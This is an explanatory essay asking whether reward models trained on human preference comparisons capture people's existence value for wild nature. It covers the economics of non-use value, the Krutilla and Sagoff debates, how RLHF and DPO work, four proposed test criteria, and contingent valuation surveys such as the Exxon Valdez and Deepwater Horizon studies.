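# Do learned reward models capture the existence value of wild nature?

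## Use value, existence value and how reward models are trained

Existence value is economists' term for the value a person attaches to the existence of a place or species they will never visit, see or use. Environmental economists have studied the idea since the 1960s, and have argued for much of that time over whether anyone can measure it. A similar question now arises for language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, because developers train them partly on judgements about which of two answers is better. A network called a reward model turns those judgements into a score, which shapes what the language model writes. If the judgements leave out existence value, the finished model may give it no weight.

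Suppose an energy ministry wants to flood a remote mountain valley for a hydroelectric reservoir. Nobody lives in the valley, and nobody will ever go there, even to film it. Its trees are too far from any road to be worth cutting, and its river reaches the sea without passing a town or a fishery. An official asks a language model whether the ministry should go ahead. One possible answer is that it should, because the dam produces electricity and nobody loses anything. Another answer weighs the electricity against many people's wish that such places go on existing. Both answers could recommend the dam, but only the second treats the destruction of the valley as a loss.

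### The parts of total economic value

Economists classify the benefits people get from nature using a scheme called total economic value. "Value" here means what people would give up for something, usually measured by willingness to pay (WTP), the most money a person would give up to obtain or keep it. The scheme mainly distinguishes use value, which people get from nature by using it, from non-use value, which they place on it apart from any use they make of it.

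The British environment ministry (Defra)'s *Enabling a Natural Capital Approach guidance* (2026), written for officials appraising policies and projects, divides use value further. Direct use value comes from taking something out of an ecosystem, such as timber, or from enjoying it in place, as walkers do. Indirect use value comes from what an ecosystem does for people without their having direct contact with it. The National Research Council's *Valuing Ecosystem Services* (2005), an American committee report on lakes, rivers, wetlands and coasts, gives the example of a mangrove swamp that weakens a storm before it reaches coastal property. Both documents also count watching a nature programme as an indirect use, which is why the remote valley must have no film crew. Option value is what people would pay to keep a future use open. Someone with no plan to visit a national park may still pay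 something to keep a visit possible, much as people pay for insurance.

Bequest value is a non-use value: the value a person puts on later generations inheriting a place or species. Defra's example is an ancient woodland. Its example of existence value, another non-use value, is a legacy to a conservation charity to help an endangered species that the donor will never see. The guidance also includes an altruistic motive, the value people put on a place being available to others alive today, such as a beach at the far end of the country.

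One person can hold several of these values at once. The National Research Council describes an oil spill on a popular beach. Bathers who cancel their trips lose use value. The spill also kills marine mammals offshore that no bather would ever have seen. People who never go to the beach may feel those deaths as a loss, and the bathers may too, in addition to losing their trips.

By construction, the valley has no direct or indirect use value. It also has no option value, because nobody will ever use it, and no altruistic value, because it has no present visitors to benefit. Later generations would inherit it, but if none of them goes there either, it has bequest value only to the extent that they too care that it exists. That leaves existence value, held by people now or passed on to people later. These values are seldom so easy to separate in real places. According to the National Research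 Council, empirical studies generally estimate non-use value as a whole without trying to distinguish the motives behind it, and many economists use "existence value" loosely for the whole of it.

Existence value also differs from intrinsic value, which some people believe nature has in itself, whether or not anybody cares about it. If everyone lost interest in the valley, its existence value would fall to zero, but any intrinsic value it had would remain. A person who holds existence value could, in principle, be just as well off with less wilderness and more of something else, whereas people who believe in intrinsic value often think that no payment makes up for the loss. But as Defra observes, many people who hold non-use values in the economists' sense also regard nature as objectively valuable, and that belief can be their reason for caring.

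### Krutilla and "Conservation Reconsidered"

For most of the twentieth century economists left such feelings out of their calculations. *The Environmental Turn in Natural Resource Economics* (Banzhaf, 2016) traces the omission to a quarrel between two founders of American conservation. Gifford Pinchot, head of the government's forestry service, wanted land put to the use that would serve the most people. John Muir, the naturalist who founded the Sierra Club, thought wild things had worth of their own, and wrote that rattlesnakes "are good for themselves". In 1906 the city of San Francisco asked to dam the Hetch Hetchy valley, inside Yosemite, for its water supply. Muir fought the plan for seven years and lost. Pinchot did not deny that the valley was beautiful, but he treated its beauty as a private feeling with no place in a public calculation, and counting only uses will favour the dam.

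The ecologist Aldo Leopold later concluded that economic arguments could not justify protecting most wild species. He doubted that more than one in twenty of the 22,000 higher plants and animals native to Wisconsin had any economic use. When one of the others was in danger, he wrote, "we invent subterfuges to give it economic importance". He gave the example of ornithologists who wanted to save songbirds and argued, on shaky evidence, that insects would eat us up if birds did not control them.

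John Krutilla, an economist at the Washington research institute Resources for the Future, shared this discomfort but responded in the opposite way. In 1958 he and Otto Eckstein had published a study of rival plans to build either one very large dam or three smaller ones in Hells Canyon, on the Snake River. They concluded that two dams would be more efficient than either plan, and set aside the appeal of the wild canyon as a consideration "in addition to economic efficiency". Krutilla came to regret this. In "Conservation Reconsidered", a 1967 article in the *American Economic Review*, he argued that his earlier method had left out one cost of a dam, the loss of the undammed place to everyone who would rather have kept it. He wrote that the survival of a great landscape or a fragile ecosystem is "a significant part of the real income of many individuals". These people valued the "mere existence"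 of natural variety, and economists later took the term "existence value" from that phrase.

Krutilla had two further reasons for thinking that the usual calculations were biased towards development. First, damming a canyon is irreversible, while preserving it keeps open the option of damming it later. Second, technology keeps finding substitutes for timber and ore, but it cannot produce another canyon. According to Banzhaf (2017), Krutilla's work turned a contest between economics and the environment into a question within economics. Leopold had said that most wild creatures have no economic value, and Krutilla replied that they already have economic value if people love them. He and two colleagues went on to assess the value of preserving Hells Canyon, after the US Supreme Court had told the federal regulator to consider whether any further dam there was in the public interest.

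### Why markets leave almost no trace of it

Krutilla had shown that existence value should be counted, but not how to measure it. The method economists trust most, revealed preference, is of little help. It infers what people value from what they do. Nobody sells clean air or quiet separately, but people buy them along with other things. The OECD's handbook *Cost‑Benefit Analysis and the Environment* describes the main techniques. What visitors spend on travelling to a lake indicates what the visit is worth to them. If two houses are alike except that one stands in cleaner air, the difference in their prices gives an estimate of what buyers will pay for the cleaner air.

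Every such technique needs a purchase that changes when the environment changes. Someone who cares about the remote valley but will never go there buys no petrol for the journey and no house with a view of it, so their spending stays the same even if the valley is flooded. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA, 2024) therefore tells its analysts that non-use values can be captured only by stated preference methods, which are surveys that ask people what they would pay or how they would choose.

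A market for protecting the valley is also unlikely to develop. Once the valley is safe, everyone who is glad of that benefits, including people who paid nothing. No seller can charge them for this benefit, so each person can leave the paying to others.

"No trace" is slightly too strong, because people do spend money on existence value, as with the charitable legacy in Defra's example or a subscription to the Sierra Club. But gifts are a poor measure of it. Many people who care give nothing because others will, a donation usually supports all of a charity's work and not one valley, and some donors give mainly for the pleasure of giving. Binder (2020), in *Is Existence Value Appropriate for Regulatory Benefit–Cost Analysis?*, lists the weak link to observable behaviour among the standing complaints about existence value, and concludes on other grounds that including it makes a cost-benefit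 analysis worse. The EPA takes nearly the opposite view, that an analysis that ignores non-use value can leave out a large part of the benefits and send resources to the wrong place.

### How a reward model comes to score an answer

Developers of language models also start from choices. The standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), begins with a base model, a network trained to predict the next word across an enormous quantity of text. A base model can continue almost any kind of document, from a dam engineer's report to an essay by Muir, but it doesn't reliably answer questions. Developers usually train it first on thousands of example conversations so that it learns to answer them.

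Next the developer gives the model a large and varied set of prompts and has it write two or more answers to each for comparison. The answers differ because the model picks its words partly at random. Asked about the valley, it might write one reply that lists the dam's benefits and another that also mentions what would disappear.

A rater then reads the answers and marks which is better, normally following written instructions about what makes an answer good. Many such choices together are called preference data. Each entry contains the prompt, the answers and the rater's choice, but usually not the reason for it. A rater who preferred the second reply about the valley may have cared about the valley, or may have found that reply clearer or more polite, or liked its length.

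The developer fits the reward model to these records. The model is typically a copy of the language model with its last part replaced, so that it gives any answer a single number instead of predicting a word. The developer adjusts the network until the answers that raters preferred tend to get higher numbers than the ones they rejected. The model can then score text that no rater has seen, on subjects that no rater has judged. Developers need this because people cannot read the millions of answers that the last stage requires, but it also means that the score for an answer about a valley may depend entirely on comparisons about other things.

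In the last stage, the language model answers new prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring kinds of answers more likely. This cycle repeats many times. Developers commonly add a penalty for straying far from the starting model, because a model trained on the score alone can end up producing odd text that scores well but reads badly. The developer then releases the language model to the public and keeps the reward model.

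Many developers now use variations on this method. Direct preference optimisation, which researchers at Stanford introduced in 2023, uses the same preference data but no separate reward model. It adjusts the language model directly to make the preferred answer in each pair more likely relative to the other. AI systems working from written principles now often replace human raters because they are cheaper and faster. In mathematics and programming, developers can often do without raters and reward answers that pass an automatic check, but no such check exists for deciding whether to flood a valley.

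### Inferring values from choices

Training a reward model on people's comparisons of answers is similar to inferring what home buyers value from house sales. Both methods assume that people's choices reflect something they care about, and estimate how much it counts. An economist cannot estimate the value of quiet from house sales if every street in the sample is equally noisy. Similarly, a reward model cannot learn existence value from preference data if the answers being compared never differed over it, or if they did but the raters chose on other grounds.

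The comparison is imperfect because a rater, unlike a house buyer, gives up nothing, and judges a piece of writing rather than deciding the fate of a place. But developers can ask raters about anything, including the valley. A rater's verdict is therefore more like a survey answer than a purchase, and could reflect existence value, which a house price never could. The base model's training text also includes a great deal by people who love wild places, so a model might give weight to existence value even if the preference data contain none, unless later training removes that weight.

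Leopold's songbirds raise a different kind of difficulty. A language model can defend a wild place by citing medicines that its plants might yield or tourists who might come one day, and so favour preservation without appealing to existence value. The remote valley example excludes those arguments by stipulation. If a model still counts the flooding as a loss, it must do so for some other reason, and the most obvious one is that people care whether the valley exists.

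## What would count as capturing existence value

A model could count the flooding of the valley as a loss without giving any weight to people's wish that the valley exist. It might instead give weight to the animals that drown, harm to the climate, or what later generations would have inherited. It might also treat wild places as valuable whether or not anybody cares about them. Each of these can lead to the same answer, that flooding the valley would be a serious loss. A tester has to change the case until they lead to different verdicts to find out which one the model relies on.

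### Separating existence value from similar concerns

Suppose the valley has trees, mosses and a river, but no creature that can suffer. Someone who values the valley's existence would still object to the dam, but someone who cares only about animal suffering would not. Economists have not always separated these two motives. Pearce, in *Economic Values and the Natural Environment*, accepts altruism towards other species as one motive for existence value, because many people want habitats preserved to spare the creatures in them pain and death. A test that counts this motive cannot distinguish valuing wild places from disliking cruelty.

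Climate damage needs a different change. Plants that rot under a reservoir give off methane, so flooding the valley could harm people far away. But if the dam replaces a coal-fired power station and cuts emissions overall, concern about the climate becomes a reason to build it. Existence value still counts against the dam, even if the climate benefit outweighs it.

Bequest value is harder to remove. Suppose geologists know that a landslide will bury the valley in thirty years, whatever the ministry does. People can then leave almost nothing of it to later generations, but they may still want it to exist until then. Aldred (1994), in *Existence Value, Welfare and Altruism*, defines bequest value as pleasure in other people's future use. If our descendants will never use the valley, they gain nothing from it that we could be glad about. Replying that they will be glad on behalf of their own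 descendants only postpones the problem. Crowards (1997), in *Nonuse Values and the Environment*, allows that people can bequeath existence value as well as use value. On either view, the landslide removes nearly all of the bequest.

A tester can put all three changes into one prompt. If the model still counts the flooding as a loss, the likeliest remaining explanations are existence value and intrinsic value. To separate those two, the tester has to change people's attitudes rather than the valley. If the prompt adds that nobody anywhere minds whether the valley survives and the model's verdict stays the same, the model must be responding to something other than existence value.

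Intrinsic value and existence value also differ in what they allow a government to do. Crowards describes a proposal to recognise the intrinsic worth of Britain's Sites of Special Scientific Interest, legally designated wildlife and geological sites, and so put them beyond economic exploitation. Protection based on existence value is weaker because it lasts only as long as the benefits exceed the costs. Aldred takes a middle position, that value needs a human valuer but that person can value a thing for its own sake. Someone who does so will plausibly give something up to keep it. In that case, a person's belief about intrinsic value would show up as existence value, and a survey could measure the strength of the belief without settling whether it is true.

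### Whether it is an economic preference

A tester needs a human value to compare the model with, and some economists have denied that existence value is a proper one. Rosenthal and Nelson (1992), in *Why existence value should not be used in cost-benefit analysis*, objected that the concept was incoherent and very difficult to measure, and worried that the range of possible existence values might have no limit. Crowards accepts that the definition does not confine such values to nature, since people may care in the same way about strangers' jobs or safety at work.

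The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *How Much Is God Worth?* adds that existence value can be negative, because some people see preserved wilderness as a waste of resources and an affront to their belief in economic progress. On the paper's view, weighing their dollars against those of wilderness lovers is an attempt to use economics to settle a religious dispute.

*Why existence value should be used in cost-benefit analysis* (Kopp, 1992) replied to the attack in the same journal issue, defending existence value as coherent and measurable in principle. As Crowards describes it, Kopp's model makes room for moral motives by treating a person's well-being as dependent on two separate things, self-interested utility and living up to an ethical code. Their willingness to pay is the utility they would give up to keep to the code. Someone might forgo a £30 meal for the sake of the valley but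 not a £3,000 holiday, and the model assumes that everybody has some such limit. Kopp defended this assumption by arguing that absolute constraints do not seem to match how people decide in practice and could leave a government with no permissible option.

Two American law professors, Posner and Sunstein (2017), later took Kopp's side in *Moral Commitments in Cost-Benefit Analysis*. They imagine a consumer, John, whose welfare depends partly on the welfare of dolphins. If dolphins suffer, John suffers, and an agency that ignores his willingness to pay treats his loss as worth nothing. Such losses can be small for each person but large in total. The EPA's rules on power stations whose cooling systems suck in and kill fish were fairly lenient, partly because saving the fish brought people few direct benefits. Critics argued that if the agency added what the whole population would pay to protect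 the fish, the total would justify far stricter rules. In 1989 a US appeals court had already found it unlawful for the Department of the Interior to consider only use value when it assessed damage to natural areas.

Posner and Sunstein count existence value only where people would feel a loss. They would exclude a payment to protect dolphins from someone who has no feeling for them and would pay purely on principle. In the economist Amartya Sen's earlier terms, they count payments motivated by sympathy but not by commitment. Aldred instead defines existence value as whatever value a person puts on a thing beyond any expected change in their own welfare, so he counts only the kind of payment that Posner and Sunstein exclude. He argues that economists define efficiency by what people choose, and that an analyst who discards choices that don't benefit the chooser would have to discard many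 use values too.

A regulator has to take a side in this, but someone testing a reward model can accept both motives. A survey answer or a rater's verdict usually doesn't show whether a person would grieve for the valley or only thinks it wrong to flood it.

Altruism towards other people causes a different problem. Suppose protecting a lake is worth £10 to Ben, who would have to pay £12 in tax for it. Ann never goes there but cares about Ben. Economists could describe her in two ways:

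- Ann's utility = f(Ann's goods, Ben's utility)
- Ann's utility = f(Ann's goods, Ben's use of the lake)

In the first case she wants Ben to be better off by his own standards, so she regrets his £12 cost as well as welcoming his £10 benefit, and has no reason to favour protection. An analyst who added her pleasure to the benefits but ignored her regret would get the wrong total. In the second case she is what economists call a paternalistic altruist. She wants Ben to have the lake even if he would have preferred to buy something else, and her wish is a further benefit. McConnell (1997), in *Does Altruism Undermine Existence Value?*, modelled three types of altruism and concluded that the implications for cost-benefit analysis conflict, depending on whether the altruist is paternalistic. The remote valley largely avoids this difficulty because nobody in Ben's position benefits from it.

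Binder's objection also applies to the valley. He assumes that cost-benefit analysis is sound and that surveys can supply the numbers it needs, but concludes that including existence value compromises three qualities the method's supporters prize: its objectivity, its common scale for different things, and the moral relevance of what it counts.

Most of these objections concern what a government should add up and give little reason to doubt that people have non-use values. Crowards cites the observation that few critics deny these values exist. A reward model could therefore reflect or miss something real even if Binder is right about cost-benefit analysis.

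### What people want as consumers and endorse as citizens

The philosopher Mark Sagoff accepted that people care about species they will never use, but denied that their willingness to pay shows how much that concern should count. In his 1981 law review essay *At the Shrine of Our Lady of Fatima*, he argued that people act as consumers to get what they want for themselves, and as citizens to achieve what they think is right for the community. His main example was himself. He had once got out of some traffic tickets through a corrupt judge, and then helped to vote the judge out. He drove everywhere, but voted for candidates who promised to tax petrol. He applauded the Endangered Species Act although he had "no earthly use for the Colorado squawfish or the Indiana bat".

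For Sagoff, a citizen's support for the Act is a judgement, and other people can ask whether it is correct. Markets can determine how many yo-yos to make, but money can't make a judgement correct, just as it can't make three the square root of six. He points out that economists give reasons for their belief that policy should be efficient, and nobody asks how much they would pay for it. He thinks that people who believe a species should survive should also be asked for their reasons instead of how much they would pay.

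Economists reply that his idea of a preference is too narrow. According to Pearce, a person who would pay for something need not be selfish. Very few people who value the remaining blue whales do so to keep open the chance of seeing one. Pearce also denies that measuring economic values commits anyone to treating them as the only values that matter. Aldred argues that a person valuing a place can act as consumer and citizen at once.

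A more practical reply is that moral judgements rarely settle how far a government should go. Posner and Sunstein discuss an American rule that makes companies disclose their use of minerals whose sale finances mass atrocities. The regulator put the cost to industry at about $5 billion and thought it reasonable. Believing that atrocities are wrong cannot settle whether $50 billion would have been too much for a slightly more effective rule.

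These replies show that unselfish wishes can have a price, but not that the price measures how good the reasons are, so Sagoff's argument still holds on that point. His argument also applies to preference data, because a rater judges what someone else ought to do, which makes her more like a voter than a shopper. She might consistently favour answers that save the valley and still be unwilling to pay a pound towards saving it. A fair human benchmark would use people's judgements as citizens and attach a cost to them, as some surveys do by asking how people would vote on a measure that would raise their taxes.

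### Why people may never mention it

People can value the existence of wild places for years without showing it, often because they have had no occasion to. Bishop and Welsh (1992), in *Existence Values in Benefit-Cost Analysis and Damage Assessment*, argue that analysts should not rule out existence values for obscure resources, because people have limited time and money to learn about them. Someone who has never heard of a valley has no opinion about it, but might be upset to learn that it had been destroyed. Other researchers suspect that people construct such values only when asked about them.

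Few survey questions elicit existence value. Aldred complains that researchers do not know which question has existence value as its answer. If they ask what people would pay for a place they will never use, respondents have to work out their total value for it and subtract the part that comes from use, which is hard to do in their heads. Raters have even less opportunity to express existence value, because they can only choose between the answers in front of them.

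People also leave out what they take for granted. Crowards reports a suggestion that existence value responds to threats to a thing's existence, and hardly changes with the size of a population that is large enough to be safe. If so, people will say little about a valley until somebody proposes to flood it, and an official who asks a model for the cheapest dam site is not saying that the valley is worthless. Raters' failure to mention wild nature in the preference data is therefore weak evidence that they do not care about it.

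### Four criteria

A reward model might capture existence value in some senses but not others. Four criteria cover the process from the raters to the finished model.

1. The value appears in the preference data. Some pairs of answers differ over whether the loss of an unused place matters. In those pairs, raters should prefer the answer that counts the loss more often than its length, clarity and tone would explain. The data fail if there are plenty of such pairs and raters show no leaning, or lean the other way. They also fail if there are no such pairs, though a reward model might still meet the second criterion thanks to its base model.

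2. The reward rises when nature is kept and every use is removed. The tester scores two answers that differ only in whether they keep the valley or flood it, after ruling out visitors, timber, medicines, animal suffering, climate damage and heirs. The model fails if the gap between the scores closes as those reasons go. It also fails if the gap is just as wide for a disused car park, because it may then simply favour leaving things as they are. A gap that stays the same when the prompt states that nobody minds would suggest intrinsic value, or a fixed habit of praising nature.

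3. The size of the effect is comparable with human trade-offs. A reward has no natural unit, so the tester has to find how much money or electricity makes up for the loss of the valley in the model's scores, and compare that with what people would accept. The model fails if it gives up the valley to save each household a penny when most people would pay several pounds to keep it. It also fails if no benefit is ever large enough. Some people do refuse every trade-off, as Crowards notes of a survey on biodiversity in which some respondents wanted protection regardless of cost, so the comparison should be with the whole spread of human answers as well as the average.

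4. The value shows in the trained model's advice and actions. An official who asks only for the cheapest reservoir site should learn from the answer what the reservoir would destroy. A model planning the route of a power line should be willing to pay slightly more to go round a bog that nobody visits, without a reminder that bogs matter. It fails if it can explain existence value perfectly well when someone asks about it, and then runs the line through the bog to save a trivial sum.

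## Measuring existence value with surveys

To judge whether a model gives a wild place too little weight, a tester needs to know roughly how much people would give up to keep it. Economists estimate this with contingent valuation. Their surveys describe a change in something nobody sells and ask people what they would pay for it, or how they would vote on it at a stated cost. According to the OECD, von Ciriacy-Wantrup suggested the idea in 1947, and Davis first applied it in 1963, to outdoor recreation. A 2011 bibliography on the method lists more than 7,500 entries from over 130 countries.

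The method is called "contingent" because the answers depend on the situation the survey describes. *Contingent Valuation* (Carson, Flores and Meade, 2001) argues that this is unavoidable because people can value only a particular plan for providing something, not the thing in the abstract. Most of the work therefore goes into writing the plan.

### Writing the questionnaire

A survey about the remote valley would first describe where it is, what grows there, and how many similar valleys the country has. People will probably pay less to save one of forty such valleys than to save the only one.

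The survey then describes the change. Without the proposed programme, the ministry permanently floods the whole valley five years from now. With the programme, the valley stays as it is and the ministry gets its electricity elsewhere at a higher price. If the description is vague, some people will value wilderness in general instead of this valley. Duration matters too. The OECD points out that saving black rhinos for fifty years is worth only a fraction of saving them indefinitely.

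The dam would take something away from people who care about the valley, so in theory the survey should ask how much compensation they would accept for losing it. But people find it hard to believe they could sell a valley, and researchers worry that respondents would name unrealistically large sums. Nearly all surveys therefore ask what people would pay to prevent the loss, which gives a lower figure.

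Donations are a poor choice of payment, because people can promise a large sum to get a project started and decide later whether to hand it over. The OECD describes an experiment on creating an open space in Boulder County, Colorado, in which people were willing to pay significantly less through a compulsory tax on every resident than through a voluntary contribution. But with compulsory payments, some people who want the programme vote against it because they object to the tax. Soon after the British government privatised the water companies, researchers met considerable resistance to a survey that proposed payment through water bills.

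The survey also needs a decision rule, which tells people how their answers will determine the outcome. For example, if most people vote for the programme, every household pays a one-off tax and the ministry drops the dam. Otherwise nobody pays and the ministry builds it. Under this rule, someone who would pay at most $60 does best to vote yes at $50 and no at $100. Economists call such a question incentive compatible, meaning people have no reason to answer untruthfully. This holds only if respondents think the survey might influence the decision and that they would really have to pay. Asking people to name the most they would pay isn't incentive compatible, because they can name a huge sum without having to pay it.

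Each person then votes at a single cost, which the researchers draw at random from a short list. This makes the groups who see each cost alike in other respects, so the researchers can attribute differences in their votes to the cost. Some surveys add a second vote, at a higher cost for people who said yes and a lower one for people who said no. This gives more information about each person but can distort the answers. For example, someone who has agreed to pay $50 and then hears a price of $100 may suspect that the government will waste the difference.

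Researchers then ask people why they voted as they did and whether they believed the description. Someone may vote no because the valley is worth less to them than the tax, or because they think the electricity company should pay. The survey ends with questions about income, age and similar facts, which researchers use to check how closely the sample resembles the population.

### From votes to a sum of money

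Suppose a survey about the valley produces the votes below. The figures are invented.

| Tax per household | Share voting yes | Increase from the previous tax | Share × increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | 80% | $10 | $8.00 |
| $50 | 55% | $40 | $22.00 |
| $100 | 35% | $50 | $17.50 |
| $200 | 15% | $100 | $15.00 |
| **Lower-bound mean** | | | **$62.50** |

The survey doesn't measure anyone's exact limit, but it shows what share of households would pay at least each amount. Eighty per cent would pay the first $10, which adds 0.80 × $10 to the average. Fifty-five per cent would pay at least $40 more, which adds 0.55 × $40. Adding the remaining amounts in the same way gives an average of $62.50 per household, or $62.5 million for a country of one million households.

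Giving each household the lowest value consistent with the votes produces the same figure. The 20 per cent who would not pay even $10 count as zero, the 25 per cent whose limit lies between $10 and $50 count as $10, the next 20 per cent as $50, the next 20 per cent as $100, and the last 15 per cent as $200. Economists call this deliberately cautious method the lower-bound Turnbull estimator. If the households in each interval were spread evenly across it, the mean would be $83.50, even assuming that nobody would pay more than $200.

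The median is the tax at which the vote would split evenly. It lies between $50, where 55 per cent vote yes, and $100, where 35 per cent do. A straight line between those two points gives a median of $62.50, which equals the lower-bound mean only by coincidence. The mean is usually well above the median, because a few households would pay a great deal. The mean is the right figure for comparing total benefits with total costs, while the median shows what a majority would accept.

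Neither calculation allows for people who want the valley flooded. They vote no, and their willingness to pay is counted as zero, although they might pay to have the dam built. The OECD describes a survey on new designs for electricity pylons in which some people preferred the old ones. The researchers asked these people what they would do to stop the change, from signing a petition to giving £30 to a protest group, and converted the answers into money. A survey about the valley might need a similar question for supporters of the dam.

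A tester also needs to know how much people differ, which an average conceals. In *Random Forests for Contingent Valuation*, Faccioli and Moeltner (2024) estimate a separate value for each respondent. A random forest is a large collection of decision trees, each of which sorts respondents into small groups by characteristics such as income or attitudes. The share of yes votes in the groups that match a person gives the probability that this person would vote yes. Repeating the prediction at every cost in the survey gives the analyst the probabilities needed to apply the lower-bound formula to that person. They tried this on a British survey about increasing biodiversity on open land. A conventional statistical model predicted negative values for some respondents, which made no sense in that survey. Their method cannot produce negative values.

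### Choice experiments

A contingent valuation survey measures the value of a change as a whole. In a choice experiment, researchers describe several options by their features, or attributes, and ask people which they prefer. One option might keep the entire valley wild at a cost of $60 per household, another might flood half of it for $20, and a third might build the full dam at no extra cost. The researchers vary the area, the cost and perhaps the number of plant species lost from one question to the next to work out how much each attribute matters to people.

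They do this by giving each option a score and assuming that people are more likely to choose options with higher scores. Suppose the choices fit best when the score is

0.03 × square kilometres kept wild − 0.02 × cost in dollars.

Each extra square kilometre adds 0.03 to the score and each dollar of cost subtracts 0.02, so the average household would pay about $1.50 (0.03 ÷ 0.02) for an extra square kilometre. Developers usually fit reward models with a closely related formula, but their scores can't be converted into money without a cost in dollars.

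Choice experiments grew out of market research, where companies wanted to know which features of a product people would pay for. They suit decisions with many possible versions, such as how high to build a dam. They can go wrong when a place is worth more or less than the sum of its parts. Someone who cares about an untouched valley may see little point in saving half of it, but a formula that gives every square kilometre the same value would put half the valley at half the value of the whole.

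### The Exxon Valdez survey

On 24 March 1989 the tanker *Exxon Valdez* hit a reef in Prince William Sound, Alaska, and spilled 11 million gallons of crude oil. It was the largest tanker spill in American waters, and few Americans had ever seen the place where it happened. The state of Alaska, preparing to sue Exxon, paid for a survey to estimate what the public had lost. *Contingent Valuation and Lost Passive Use* (Carson, Mitchell and colleagues, 2003) describes how the survey was designed over eighteen months, with six focus groups and four pilot surveys. "Passive use" is another name for non-use.

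Interviewers visited a random sample of homes across the United States and completed 1,043 interviews, a response rate of 75.2 per cent. They spent almost half of each forty-minute interview explaining the spill and a plan to prevent another. They told people that the oil had killed between 75,000 and 150,000 seabirds and sea ducks, that it threatened no Alaskan bird species with extinction, and that scientists expected the bird populations to recover within three to five years. They showed photographs of the Sound and its wildlife, but none of oiled birds.

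Under the plan, two Coast Guard ships would escort every tanker through the Sound for ten years, preventing accidents and containing any oil that escaped. Oil companies would pay a special tax, and each household would pay extra federal tax once. Before the vote, the interviewer read out reasons for voting against the plan, including that the money might be needed for more important things.

The plan would cost the household $10, $30, $60 or $120. At $10, 67 per cent voted for it. The share fell to 52 per cent at $30, 51 per cent at $60 and 34 per cent at $120. Everyone then voted again at a higher or lower cost. Carson and colleagues treated "not sure" as no. Near the end of the interview, they let people who only weakly supported the plan change their votes.

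The estimated median was $30.30 per household, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about $26 to $35. Multiplying the median by about 91 million English-speaking households gave $2.8 billion, the total used in Alaska's original report. Using a mean instead gives a much larger total from the same votes. The lower-bound mean of $53.60 gives $4.87 billion, and a mean from a fitted curve gives $7.19 billion. Most of the uncertainty therefore came from the choice of average rather than the sample size.

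Some people had also valued a different plan from the one described. Some thought another spill would do more damage than the first, others doubted that the escort ships would work, and 18 per cent had protested, before being asked for their reasons, that Exxon or the oil companies should pay. Adjusting for all three raised the median to $48. But when another survey organisation put the same questions to a national sample two years later, it got almost identical estimates to the original ones.

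Exxon settled the state and federal lawsuits for $1 billion and had also spent more than $2 billion on its response and on restoration. The Coast Guard later introduced a programme much like the one in the survey. After that, a tanker leaving Valdez had steering trouble and came within about 100 feet of the rocks before its escort pushed it away.

### The NOAA panel

Exxon paid for research critical of contingent valuation. The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) had to write rules for assessing damage from oil spills, so it asked a panel of experts whether the method was reliable. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Robert Solow, both Nobel laureates, chaired the panel. *Report of the NOAA Panel on Contingent Valuation* (Arrow, Solow and colleagues, 1993) shaped the field for decades.

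The panel recommended random samples, interviews in person where possible, and a yes-or-no vote on a tax. It said surveys should let people decline to vote, ask them to explain their votes, and remind them of other natural places that remain undamaged and of other things they could buy. It also said researchers should test whether photographs or the interviewer's presence affect the answers. If two designs seem equally good, researchers should choose the one likely to give the lower value, to offset people's tendency to overstate what they would pay.

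Arrow and colleagues put the burden of proof on the people running a survey. They would call its findings unreliable if many people refused to answer, if respondents didn't understand the task or disbelieved the description, or if their answers varied too little with the amount of damage. They concluded that a survey which followed the guidelines closely could be the "starting point" for a court's assessment of damages, including lost non-use value, but they did not think it could determine the amount within narrow limits.

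The panel also suggested, in a proposal few people remember, that the government agree on values for a few standard oil spills. Later surveys could then ask whether people would pay more or less to prevent a new spill than to prevent one of the standard ones. The panel suggested this because market researchers had found surveys better at showing which products people prefer than at predicting how much they will buy. Someone testing a reward model could similarly ask people to rank several threatened places. Their ranking may be a more reliable benchmark than the dollar value of any one place, and it is easier to compare with the model's scores.

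Another of the panel's distinctions affects what the *Exxon Valdez* survey measured. If people care only that species survive, they lose no non-use value when an accident kills many birds but endangers no species. But people who also care about the state of the place lose some every year until it recovers. The survey's respondents had heard that the birds would return within a few years, and most still voted to pay at least $10. The dam would destroy the valley permanently, so a value from Prince William Sound could not simply be applied there.

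### The Deepwater Horizon survey

In April 2010 a blowout at a BP well in the Gulf of Mexico destroyed the *Deepwater Horizon* drilling rig and caused a much larger spill, which a federal judge later put at 134 million gallons. Economists and survey researchers working for the government trustees of the Gulf's natural resources spent more than three years developing a new survey. Between October 2013 and July 2014, nearly 150 interviewers questioned 3,656 adults in their homes, and the response rate was 48 per cent.

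Interviewers told people that another spill would happen within fifteen years unless the government paid for a prevention programme. Each person voted on a one-off household tax of $15, $65, $135, $265 or $435. To make the vote seem real, the researchers had first written to each address on Department of Commerce letterhead, stressing that the study mattered for policy.

They also tested whether people would pay more to prevent more damage. Half the sample heard about oiled marshes, dead birds and lost recreation trips. The other half also heard about harm to dolphins, deep-water corals, snails, young fish and young sea turtles. At every tax level, support was higher for the programme that prevented the longer list of injuries, and support for both programmes fell as the tax rose. The lower-bound mean willingness to pay was $136 per household for the shorter list and $153 for the longer one.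 Critics dispute whether differences of this size are large enough.

With the longer list, the shares answering yes, from the lowest tax to the highest, were 57.7, 48.8, 38.0, 34.6 and 28.1 per cent. Applying the formula from the valley example to these shares gives about $152 per household, very close to the published $153. Multiplying $153 by 112.6 million households gives the study's total of $17.2 billion. This estimate depends heavily on the top tax. If the survey had stopped at $265, the same formula would have given only about $105 per household. The median was much lower, between $15 and $65.

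The totals from the two spills are therefore not directly comparable, since $2.8 billion comes from a median and $17.2 billion from a mean. They also differ in how much use value they include. The Gulf survey covered lost recreation trips as well as wildlife, and its $17.2 billion is the total people would pay to prevent the damage. BP agreed in 2016 to pay $20.8 billion, of which $8.8 billion was for natural resources. How the survey influenced the settlement is confidential.

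### Separating non-use value from the total

An angler's vote to pay for protecting a lake doesn't show how much of the payment is for the fishing and how much is for the lake's existence. The survey measures the total, which is the figure a government needs to decide whether to protect the lake. Estimating the non-use part requires further assumptions.

Researchers can survey people who will never use the place. Whatever these non-users would pay is non-use value by definition, but users may place a different non-use value on it, because they know the place better and may care more about it. Non-users are also hard to identify with certainty. A third of the *Exxon Valdez* respondents said that their household was very or somewhat likely to visit Alaska. They tended to be willing to pay somewhat more than the others, although the evidence for the difference was weak. Some of the value that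 the survey attributed to passive use may therefore reflect hopes of a trip.

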